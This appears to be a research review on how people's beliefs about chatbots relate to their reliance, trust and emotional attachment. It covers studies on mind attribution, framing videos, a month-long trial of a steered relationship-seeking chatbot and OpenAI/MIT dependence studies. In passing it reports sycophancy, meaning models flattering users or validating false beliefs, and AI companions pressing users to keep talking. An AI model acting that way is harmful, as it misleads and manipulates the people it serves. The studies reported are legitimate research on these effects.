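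Part of the explanation is that people rated ChatGPT as more conscious when they attributed more experience or more intelligence to it. These two beliefs were associated with advice-taking in opposite directions, so the associations could roughly cancel out. Self-reported trust could still rise with consciousness ratings, because both reflect a broad opinion of ChatGPT, and someone enthusiastic about it may rate it highly on both. "Trust in general" also covers much more than population figures. For trust in ChatGPT's advice on the countries task, the correlation with consciousness ratings was only 0.11, and the Bayesian test was inconclusive. People's reported trust in that advice did correspond to how much they had followed it, with a correlation of 0.58.

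These findings are correlational. The researchers did not manipulate people's beliefs about ChatGPT, so the study cannot show that believing it is intelligent makes people follow its advice. People who know little about geography, for example, might both think more highly of ChatGPT and have more reason to switch to its answers. Habits with other products may also matter. Frequent users of digital assistants such as Siri took more advice, whereas frequent users of companion apps took less and attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. If companion app users doubt chatbots' facts for some unrelated reason, that could explain part of the negative correlation. The advice itself probably did not shape the ratings of intelligence and experience, which were similar whichever task people did first and unrelated to how accurate the advice had been.

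Experiments that vary a chatbot's behavior provide some causal evidence, but only about self-reported trust. Besides varying warmth and competence, Kadambi and colleagues had 57 people talk to chatbots that differed in two kinds of empathy. Users trusted a chatbot more, by about half a point out of 7, when it showed that it understood their feelings. Appearing to share those feelings made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust.

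Yazan and colleagues found a similar split in the flood-barrier experiment. People who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to follow it and reject the experts' budget, while emotional trust was not significantly associated with their decision. The researchers measured trust after the decision, so some people may have raised their opinion of the assistant to justify having followed it. The two kinds of trust were also strongly correlated (about 0.77), so their contributions are hard to separate.

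### Machine, tool or companion

Researchers have to change people's beliefs about a chatbot's mind to find out whether those beliefs cause reliance. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* with three videos, each less than five minutes long. They based the videos on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we can explain a complicated thing by its physical workings, by what it is designed to do, or by its beliefs and intentions.

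The machine video explains that an LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, such as "beach" or "mountains" to complete a sentence about a favourite summer activity. The tool video lists uses such as summarizing documents and gives tips for writing better prompts. The companion video compares talking to an LLM with talking to a close friend who truly cares, and ends by calling LLMs "social and intelligent beings". All three have the same narrator, similar graphics and much the same explanation of how LLMs learn from data.

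In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated how much LLMs had each of 40 capacities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into three groups: cognitive (roughly, intelligence), emotional (roughly, experience) and physiological (bodily states).

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
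|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings of both cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, so viewers were probably not just repeating what they had heard. Some may still have guessed what the researchers expected. Even after hearing that an LLM was like a caring friend, most people gave its emotional capacities low ratings.

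The companion video did not make people trust LLMs more. Its viewers rated their trust in LLM output at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for viewers of the tool video. Explaining what a system is useful for seems to have made it more credible than describing it as caring.

Other studies have changed only the words used to describe AI, without finding a change in people's beliefs about it. Stone's conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025) reports that whether a news story used humanlike or computational metaphors had no effect on the mental capacities that 529 people attributed to LLMs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which people read seven or eight pages of articles about LLMs or recommendation systems. One version referred, for example, to how LLMs "think and make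 the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures, such as whether AI will replace experts or escape human control, and was inconclusive on the thirteenth.

Hou and colleagues did not ask about mental capacities, so only Stone's result directly conflicts with the video experiment. The results probably conflict because the companion video uses humanlike words and also claims that LLMs understand people and show compassion, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the content of their articles constant. They also gave articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI to 97 people, who came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and of how well safety tests work. People seem to respond more to a text's claims about AI than to its metaphors.

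### What the videos did to reliance

Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants, all of whom used LLMs twice a week or less. The companion video again raised mind attribution, with no sign that its effect had changed in nine months, even though public opinion about AI had shifted. The later participants gave LLMs lower cognitive ratings overall than the earlier ones (5.22 compared with 5.58), but similar emotional ratings.

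This time, participants also answered eight obscure two-choice questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach, with help from an invented AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses, which were about 100 words long and wrong half the time. Half of the responses also contradicted themselves. One stated that food takes about 7 seconds to reach the stomach, then added that it stays in the oesophagus for around 30.

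Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75.49 per cent of the time. The rate varied little between groups, at 76.58 per cent after the companion video, 75.10 per cent after the machine video, 74.42 per cent after the tool video and 75.83 per cent with no video. None of these differences was significant, but with about 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of three or four points.

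An exploratory analysis tested whether particular beliefs were associated with reliance, regardless of which video participants had seen. Participants who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities higher agreed with Theta more often, while ratings of emotional capacities did not predict agreement. This supports Colombatto and colleagues' finding for intelligence, with a different task and different ratings, but does not replicate their negative result for experience.

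The size of this correlation helps explain why the companion video had so little effect. Each extra point of cognitive rating went with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. If that relationship were entirely causal, the half-point rise the video produced in the first experiment would increase agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, from 75.5% to 77%. An experiment would need well over a thousand people per group to detect this reliably. The result is therefore evidence against the video having a large effect on reliance, but it is what we would expect if attributed intelligence had a small effect.

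The video also could not test these beliefs separately, because it raised both cognitive and emotional ratings. If attributing intelligence to a chatbot increases reliance and attributing feelings to it reduces reliance, the two effects could have offset each other. A better experiment would convince one group that a chatbot is intelligent without convincing them that it cares, and do the reverse with another group.

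Using Theta may also have weakened the video's effect. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities after answering the questions rated them at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who rated them before. This comparison was exploratory, but a few self-contradictory answers might well undo some of the effect of a flattering video.

### Beliefs, ratings and decisions

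Both studies suggest that reliance is associated more with the competence people attribute to an AI than with the feelings they attribute to it. The video results also show that it is easier to change what people say about an AI's mind than what they do with its answers. Some of this gap is expected, because a rating scale directly measures beliefs about the topic of the video, while a decision also depends on the question, the answer and what the person already believes.

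In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found another gap between ratings and behaviour. Participants made a real donation decision after discussing it with an AI, after discussing it with another person, or without advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that greater trust does not change behaviour, because people who had no advice made similar donations. Neither kind of adviser appears to have had much influence on average, so there was little influence for greater trust to increase.

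Some researchers think that a humanlike manner matters more than these results suggest. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, a 2025 paper, treats LLMs' humanlike language as their most fundamental feature contributing to overreliance. Follow-up questions, empathy and a confident tone all influence how competent and trustworthy a model seems. This is compatible with the finding that people follow advice from chatbots they consider competent, because fluent language may help make a chatbot seem competent. The video experiment did not test this, since all participants read equally fluent answers from Theta, whatever they had watched.

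A voice may have a similar effect. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, showed 1,485 US adults prepared answers to 20 questions about cooking, careers, travel, health disorders and medication. Some participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud. These participants rated the system as more humanlike and the same answers as more accurate than those who only read them. This held from Generation Z to the baby boomers. But participants did not have to act on the answers. Hearing a text while reading it may also help people understand it, which could raise its rated accuracy without changing how much of a mind they attribute to the system.

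In the two main studies, participants risked nothing by being wrong about facts such as the population of Colombia or the speed of swallowed food. They spent minutes on the tasks, read prewritten advice and could not question the AI. The results are therefore weak evidence of how someone who has confided in a chatbot for months would respond to its advice about changing medication. The AI also gave wrong answers much more often than a good current chatbot would. Chen and colleagues had no group that answered without Theta, so they could not measure how much of the agreement was due to its influence. Participants agreed with Theta slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because many of the questions invite a common misconception that Theta's wrong answers repeated.

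### Presenting AI as a machine

A video presenting chatbots as machines did not lower people's reliance overall, but it made them more sensitive to contradictions. Telling people that a chatbot is a machine would be a natural remedy if thinking of it as a companion encouraged overreliance.

| Share of answers that matched Theta's | Machine video | All groups |
|---|---|---|
| Theta's response was consistent | 87.26% | 85.15% |
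| Theta's response contradicted itself | 57.05% | 62.33% |

The interaction between video and consistency was significant (*p* = .012) in an analysis planned in advance. This may be because people who have just learned that an LLM predicts one word after another find it easier to believe that it has produced nonsense. But viewers of the machine video also accepted consistent answers slightly more often than average. Half of those answers were wrong too, and errors are harder to catch when an answer is coherent.

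Rejecting contradictory answers did not make participants more accurate either. Across all groups, they were right on 45.06 per cent of questions when Theta was consistent and 44.87 per cent when it contradicted itself. The researchers had made exactly half of the self-contradictory responses correct, so a person who distrusted them rejected right answers as often as wrong ones. Outside the experiment, a contradiction may be a better sign of error, and people can check the answer. Participants did want to check, and wrote a follow-up question for 43 per cent of contradictory responses, compared with 22 per cent of consistent ones. The machine video might therefore help more where people can look things up, but this would need to be tested.

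A reminder that the chatbot is an AI seems to do even less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. This imitated sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of good advice. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on what people thought of the chatbot or how right they believed they were. Participants presumably already knew they were talking to an AI, so the banner gave them no new information.

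Banners that warned of the flattery itself lowered trust in the chatbot by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. They did not significantly reduce people's belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues see a gap between how people perceive the chatbot and how much it influences them, but the warnings may have had a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm. The estimated reductions in people's belief that they were right were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much smaller than some of the effects on trust. The margins of error include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, which exceed the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen as the smallest effect of interest.

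Lessons about AI have had mixed results. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson failed to reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of an LLM in a science task. Familiarity with AI is unlikely to prevent overreliance on its own. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who described themselves as more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed its advice more.

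In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), participants relied on an AI less for writing when told about values it might hold. Having values is a rather humanlike quality, so this result suggests that people can become more careful with AI without thinking of it as a mere machine. Someone who suspects that a writing assistant has its own point of view has a specific reason to check its suggestions, which a banner or a lesson on next-word prediction does not provide.

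## A month with an AI made to seek a relationship

People in the experiments described so far spent minutes with a chatbot, too little time for much attachment to form. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people talk to one for a month. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned people to chatbots that were more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking AI shows personality, simulates emotion, discloses things about itself and signals that it is invested in the user. Because assignment was random, the trial can show whether acting this way causes attachment.

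### Steering vectors

An LLM processes text in layers. Each layer represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations shifts them in one direction, and the right direction makes the model's replies show more of some trait.

To find the direction for relationship-seeking, the researchers had three LLMs write scenarios, such as a user asking for facts or for emotional support. Each came with a warm, relationship-seeking reply and a cold, relationship-avoiding one. Training on nearly 16,000 of these examples left the model itself alone and adjusted only the vector, *v*, so as to increase

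log [*p*ᵥ(warm) ÷ *p*(warm)] − log [*p*ᵥ(cold) ÷ *p*(cold)].

Here *p* is the probability that the unmodified model gives a reply, and *p*ᵥ is the probability after adding the vector. If the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the expression equals log 2 − log ½, or log 4. Training also subtracted the vector at random and rewarded the opposite change, so that subtracting it could make the model colder.

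In the trial, the software added λ*v* to the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The number λ sets the dose, and the trial used −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Positive doses add the vector *v*, negative doses subtract it, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, while their coherence hardly changed.

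Prompting a chatbot to be warm is simpler than steering it, but users can override the prompt. When simulated users asked for a less friendly style, models that had only been prompted to be warm dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models moved by less than 0.25 points. Llama at λ = 0 was as easily swayed as the prompted models, so the main comparison excludes it and compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The differences reported below are therefore between a warm chatbot and a deliberately cold one, and could be a good deal smaller between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one.

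The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The average sycophancy score rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range than the trial used. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) found a similar side effect in chatbots trained to sound warmer, which were up to 40 per cent more likely to validate users' false beliefs. Conversely, *The geometry of yes* describes how suppressing positive emotion in a model makes it less sycophantic but harsher. Some of the trial's apparent effects of relationship-seeking may therefore come from the model agreeing with users.

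### Who talked to it, and about what

The main trial had 2,026 participants, chosen to match the UK adult population on census characteristics. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and gave some of the chatbots access to the user's earlier conversations.

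A second trial drew 1,506 people from the same pool and used the same versions of the AI, but each person had only one conversation and answered a final questionnaire a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons of one conversation with a month of conversations are weaker evidence than comparisons of the warm and cold versions.

Most measures used a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average for the warm versions minus the average for the cold ones in the month-long trial.

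| Measure | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.40 |
| Engaging | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure | +2.47 |
| Seen as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.01 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.93 |

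"Reliance" has a broader meaning here than in the earlier experiments. It covers wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. Nobody checked whether the advice was right, so the 2.71-point rise is not evidence of overreliance.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that have stopped being enjoyable. Kirk and colleagues asked whether liking and wanting also diverge with relationship-seeking AI. They measured liking after every conversation by asking people how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which people reported each week by rating how sad they felt when the conversations ended.

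Liking changed much as the hypothesis predicts. After the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by just 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session. So slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold chatbots, and the rest came from people tiring of the warm ones.

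Companies commonly train chatbots on people's preferences in single conversations. A company that compared these versions on the first day would have overestimated how much more engaging users would find the warm ones a month later.

Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and it rose faster the more relationship-seeking the chatbot was. People also felt less understood by the chatbot each week, and this decline was steeper with more relationship-seeking versions.

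Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Attachment theory would predict this timing, because it expects distress when separation is near. A gradually building craving seems to fit the timing less well. Losing a regular paid activity may also have contributed to the rise in every group, but not to the difference between the warm and cold groups.

The researchers also estimated whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month.

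| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The paper treats the 23.4 per cent whose distress rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. For every 20 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more fell into this group. The figure was one in 12 for a warm chatbot on emotional topics compared with a cold one on politics. The paper calls these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology, but the harm here is a rise in one questionnaire measure and a fall in another, however small. The statistical model also pulls uncertain individual trends towards the average, which was rising for sadness, so some people with no clear trend of their own were probably counted as having a rising one.

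The summary of a talk by Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), describes the results as "addiction-like patterns", but the paper notes two differences from addiction: the highest dose did not produce the most attachment, and the trial found no explicit harm. Participants also had little chance to show addictive behaviour because they were paid to talk on a fixed schedule. Nobody could lose control of their use, and the trial cannot show whether those who felt sad would have come back unpaid.

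The trial supplies some of the evidence missing from the 12 attachment studies Dolan reported on, because it included questions about separation and randomised the chatbot's manner. Distress at separation is only one of the four functions of an attachment bond. Wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions comes close to a second, which is turning to the attachment figure when distressed. The trial did not test whether the chatbot served as a secure base that made people more confident elsewhere in life.

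### Saying goodbye

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. This free choice could reveal attachment because pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time unpaid.

About 44 per cent chose to say goodbye, compared with 28 per cent in the single-conversation trial. They had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 points against 35.9), so they probably weren't only being polite. Leaving may be harder with commercial products, since *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) found that AI companions constantly encouraged users to stay.

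But the only behavioural measure of attachment, whether people said goodbye to the chatbot, did not confirm the questionnaires on the main comparison. People with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones (*p* = .389). Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions, which fits the attachment ratings, but they were also common with the coldest version. The researchers suggest that people were curious how such a functional system would respond to a social ritual. In support, they note that 15.8 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5 per cent for any other version. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

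### Moderate warmth had the largest effect

Liking, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at around λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. An AI that claims to have lived through things, or is overly emotional, may seem fake. Jang and colleagues' machinelike AI counsellor also became less appealing when it disclosed too much about itself.

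The researchers also tested how relationship-seeking ordinary models are. They gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 0 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 scored about as high as the steered Llama would at λ = 0.27, so the researchers warned that current products are approaching the level of relationship-seeking that had the greatest effect.

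The worry is reasonable, but the estimate is rough. The trial tested no doses between 0 and 0.5, so the estimated effect at 0.27 comes from a curve fitted to five points. Two models with the same score may also differ in other ways that matter to users, such as how clever or sycophantic they are.

### Beliefs about consciousness

After a month with a warm chatbot, people were more likely to say that AI seems conscious when they interact with it. They also believed somewhat more strongly that AI systems in general really are conscious, feel emotions, have self-awareness and experience pleasure and pain, though most participants still did not believe this. People in the single-conversation trial showed no such shift a month later, which suggests that changing people's view of AI in general takes repeated contact.

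The trial provides good causal evidence that humanlike behaviour leads people to attribute a mind to AI, including consciousness. In the ten-country project, humanlike cues had no significant effect on beliefs about consciousness after a few minutes. The trial also shows that humanlike behaviour increases some signs of attachment, but not that attributing a mind to AI causes this increase. The researchers randomised the chatbot's manner, not people's beliefs about its mind, and measured beliefs about consciousness only at the end.

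Belief that AI really is conscious rose in a straight line as the chatbot was made more relationship-seeking, but attachment peaked before the highest level and then fell. This counts against the idea that attachment simply follows from seeing AI as conscious. Attributing a mind to a chatbot may still contribute to attachment, but something else must also play a part, perhaps whether people enjoy its manner.

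In the trial, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made it seem slightly more like a friend (+2.98 points) and made AI seem more conscious (+4.53), but had little other effect. Participants did notice the memory, since 83.6 per cent of those whose chatbot had one thought it was personalised, compared with 33.0 per cent of the others. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, a theoretical paper by Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), had predicted that an AI which remembers its user would come to seem irreplaceable. Four weeks of short chats may give an AI too little to remember for this effect to appear.

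### Mood, loneliness and health

Warm chatbots improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.89 points more than cold ones did, though this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on longer-term emotional health (a score combining standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (a similar score for loneliness and social connection). The warm versions changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations and social health by 0.05. The margins of error rule out a benefit over the cold versions of more than about 0.06 for emotional health and 0.13 for social health.

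The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved by 0.16 standard deviations, while the emotional group had not changed. The researchers therefore describe emotional conversations as a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

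This does not fit well with the paper's abstract, which concludes that extensive AI use over a month brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The people who talked about politics do seem to have benefited, unless the two trials attracted different people. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that a warm manner brought no health benefit over a cold one. Neither trial had a group that used no AI.

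Kirk and colleagues suggest that any harm may come from AI crowding out healthier activities. Five to ten minutes of use a day is unlikely to displace much, but a later experiment tested the idea more directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (β = −0.10) and led people to spend more time socialising and meet more people in person. Some reported asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. Since 84.4 per cent of participants used AI mostly for productivity, the crowding out may have little to do with attachment or a humanlike manner.

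Longer-term evidence is less clear about causes. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, companionship use may make loneliness worse over time. But participants chose for themselves whether to use chatbots, so whatever led them to seek company from AI may also have made them lonelier later.

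In the month-long trial, people who started with poorer social health found the chatbots less engaging but ended up more interested in AI companionship. Heavy AI users scored 11.4 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used AI. Such groups scored higher across all versions of the chatbot, and none of 104 tests found that combining a warm manner with emotional topics affected one kind of person more than another. The paper calls these groups more susceptible, but heavy users may score higher simply because they already like AI and their answers to every questionnaire reflect that.

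### How large the effects are

Six points out of 100 is a modest difference in sadness, particularly between two versions designed to be very different. The average participant still saw the warm chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. Small average effects can matter when very many people use a product, and they can hide large effects on a few people, but this trial was not designed to find those people. It sampled the general population and monitored participants' welfare throughout.

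Assigning the conversations could have made the results either too low or too high. Someone who seeks out a chatbot after a break-up is likely to form a stronger bond than someone completing a daily task. But many participants would probably have stopped after a few days without pay. All the results also come from one steered model, which was far smaller than the leading systems of the time. The trial described in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used a commercial chatbot instead.

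### Usefulness and users' goals

Participants grew more attached to the warm chatbots but did not rate them as significantly more helpful. The difference in helpfulness was 0.22 points, with a margin of error from −1.85 to 2.29, and it did not change significantly over the month. If people had become attached because the warm chatbots helped them more, they should have rated those chatbots as more helpful.

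The contrast between topics was sharper. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, but rated their chatbot 4.34 points less helpful. Part of the difference in reliance comes from the questions used to measure it, because a person is more likely to act on advice about a quarrel with a sister than on a conversation about tax policy.

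The trial recorded users' opinions of how helpful the model was but did not measure task performance, so it cannot show whether attachment made anyone worse at achieving a goal. The model's scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics changed little between λ = −1 and λ = 1, so the warm versions were probably about as capable as the cold ones. But a sycophantic model can give users the answer they want even when it is capable of giving the right one, and users may still find it helpful.

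Relationship-seeking AI may also change people's goals. In a theoretical paper, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues criticize work on aligning AI with human goals for usually treating those goals as fixed before the person meets the AI. The trial gives a small example of such a change. A month with a warm chatbot raised people's intention to seek companionship from AI by 5.83 points compared with a cold one, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. Someone who then spends more evenings with a chatbot is achieving a goal that the chatbot helped to create, and this would count as a good result in a study that measured only success at current goals.

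The researchers collected data on whether the chatbots influenced decisions. Each week, participants talked with their chatbot about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers left those results for a separate paper.

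## Heavy ChatGPT use and dependence: the OpenAI and MIT studies

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional dependence on ChatGPT, which is a general assistant, unlike the relationship-seeking chatbot that Kirk and colleagues built. One was a four-week randomised trial, and the other examined how OpenAI's customers used ChatGPT. The trial can show whether a more expressive voice or a certain kind of topic makes people dependent on ChatGPT. The studies' most consistent finding is that heavy use is linked to dependence, but neither study can show whether heavy use causes it.

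### The four-week trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, gave people in the United States ChatGPT accounts and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging voice. They instructed the neutral voice to be formal and keep its emotions in check, and the engaging voice to be spirited and reflect the user's emotions.

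The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of three topic conditions. Some people chose their own topics, some received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and others received a daily non-personal prompt, such as ideas for budgeting.

The results cover only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Those 981 exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row, sent too few messages or returned a survey late. At least 99 people remained in each of the nine combinations of voice and topic, so dropout doesn't seem to have been much higher in any one of them. But the results describe only the minority who kept up a daily task for a month in return for $100.

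To measure emotional dependence, the researchers averaged people's agreement, from 1 to 5, with five statements adapted from a scale about dependence on other people. One was "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available", and another was that losing access would be unbearable. Eleven other statements measured problematic use, including lost sleep, failed attempts to cut down and lying to family about it. Only one of the eleven was directly about getting things done. It was that using the chatbot caused the person to procrastinate and delay necessary tasks. The researchers averaged it with the other ten and reported no separate result.

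Most participants disagreed with nearly all the statements about dependence and problematic use. After a week, the average score was 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, and neither changed significantly over the following weeks. Because the first measurement came after a week, the trial would have missed any dependence that formed in the first few days.

### Text and voice

The table shows how long each group talked and how its final dependence score compared with the text group's among people who chatted for the same amount of time.

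| Version | Minutes a day | Dependence compared with text (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | Baseline |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.11 |

The two voices differ by only 0.04 points, so there is no sign that the more expressive one made people more dependent. The advantage of both voices over text is less certain, because voice led people to talk for longer, and comparing only people who talked for equally long partly undoes the randomisation. A second analysis of all the weekly scores found no significant difference in dependence between text and either voice.

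The first analysis's results also seem less precise than reported. The analysis covers 981 people but reports 4,896 degrees of freedom, a figure that depends on how many observations are assumed to be independent. Counting each person's five weekly records as five different people would give that number. If so, the true margins of error are about √5, or 2.2, times as wide as reported. The link between heavy use and dependence would still hold after this correction, but several of the trial's other results would not.

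The result for the engaging voice seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' trial, where people felt sadder about parting from a warm chatbot than a cold one. The studies asked different questions, which may partly explain the difference. Someone who would be a little sad to lose a chatbot can report this on a sadness scale from 0 to 100, but is unlikely to agree that they feel "an unbearable emptiness" when it distances itself from them.

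### Heavy use as a cause and as a symptom

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were more dependent on it at the end of the month. After adjusting for the first week's score, each extra standard deviation of daily use (between two and three minutes) was associated with a dependence score about 0.1 points higher. Longer daily use was also associated with slightly more problematic use, slightly more loneliness and slightly less contact with other people.

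Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot beyond the required five minutes, so heavy use could cause dependence or result from it. Someone who has come to need the chatbot will open it more often.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), OpenAI's companion paper, illustrates how hard it is to tell whether isolation leads to ChatGPT use or the reverse. Participants who had less social contact at the start went on to use ChatGPT for longer (*r* = −0.09), which suggests that isolation leads to use. But social contact also declined more over the month among those who used it for longer (*r* = −0.217), which suggests that use leads to isolation. Both correlations are weak, and even the larger one accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in how people's social contact changed.

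The second correlation does not prove that use leads to isolation either. A participant who moved to a new city halfway through the month might see friends less and talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for how sociable people were at the start does not account for later changes like this.

People who began with little social contact tended to gain some, whereas one might expect them to lose more if isolation and ChatGPT use each increased the other. Phang and colleagues point out that the gain may be regression to the mean, since people who give an unusually low score once tend to give a more ordinary one next time. The data therefore neither establish a vicious circle of isolation and ChatGPT use nor rule one out.

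The groups randomly assigned to voice used ChatGPT for 28 to 42 per cent longer than the text group, but apparently did not become more dependent. This is only tentative evidence that extra time alone does not cause dependence, because talking differs from typing in other ways and the researchers had to estimate how long people spent typing.

A better test would randomly assign the amount of use. Zhao and colleagues did this by having some ChatGPT users give up AI for two weeks, which slightly reduced their loneliness. That supports the idea that AI use can cause some isolation but does not show that heavy use causes emotional dependence.

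### A small group of emotional users

In the other study, Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated checks on more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. A language model first classified whether a conversation touched on themes such as loneliness or dependence. If so, it checked for more specific signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user "honey".

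The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They defined heavy users as anyone who ranked among its top 1,000 users on at least one day of the study. About 6,000 of them held most of their conversations in English. Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations. A given sign appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

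ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, but a trial of 981 ordinary volunteers may include only a handful who use it in intensely emotional ways, which is too few to show whether it harms them.

Among heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, emotional signs mostly stayed level or became rarer over time, but in a small group they became more common. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives caused the increase. They also surveyed 4,076 users, and only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did showed more emotional signs in their conversations.

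The two studies together show that usage data alone can mislead people into thinking that voice itself makes conversations more emotional. On the platform, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where people could not choose between the two, messages from the text group contained more emotional content. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

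### Two studies with comparison groups

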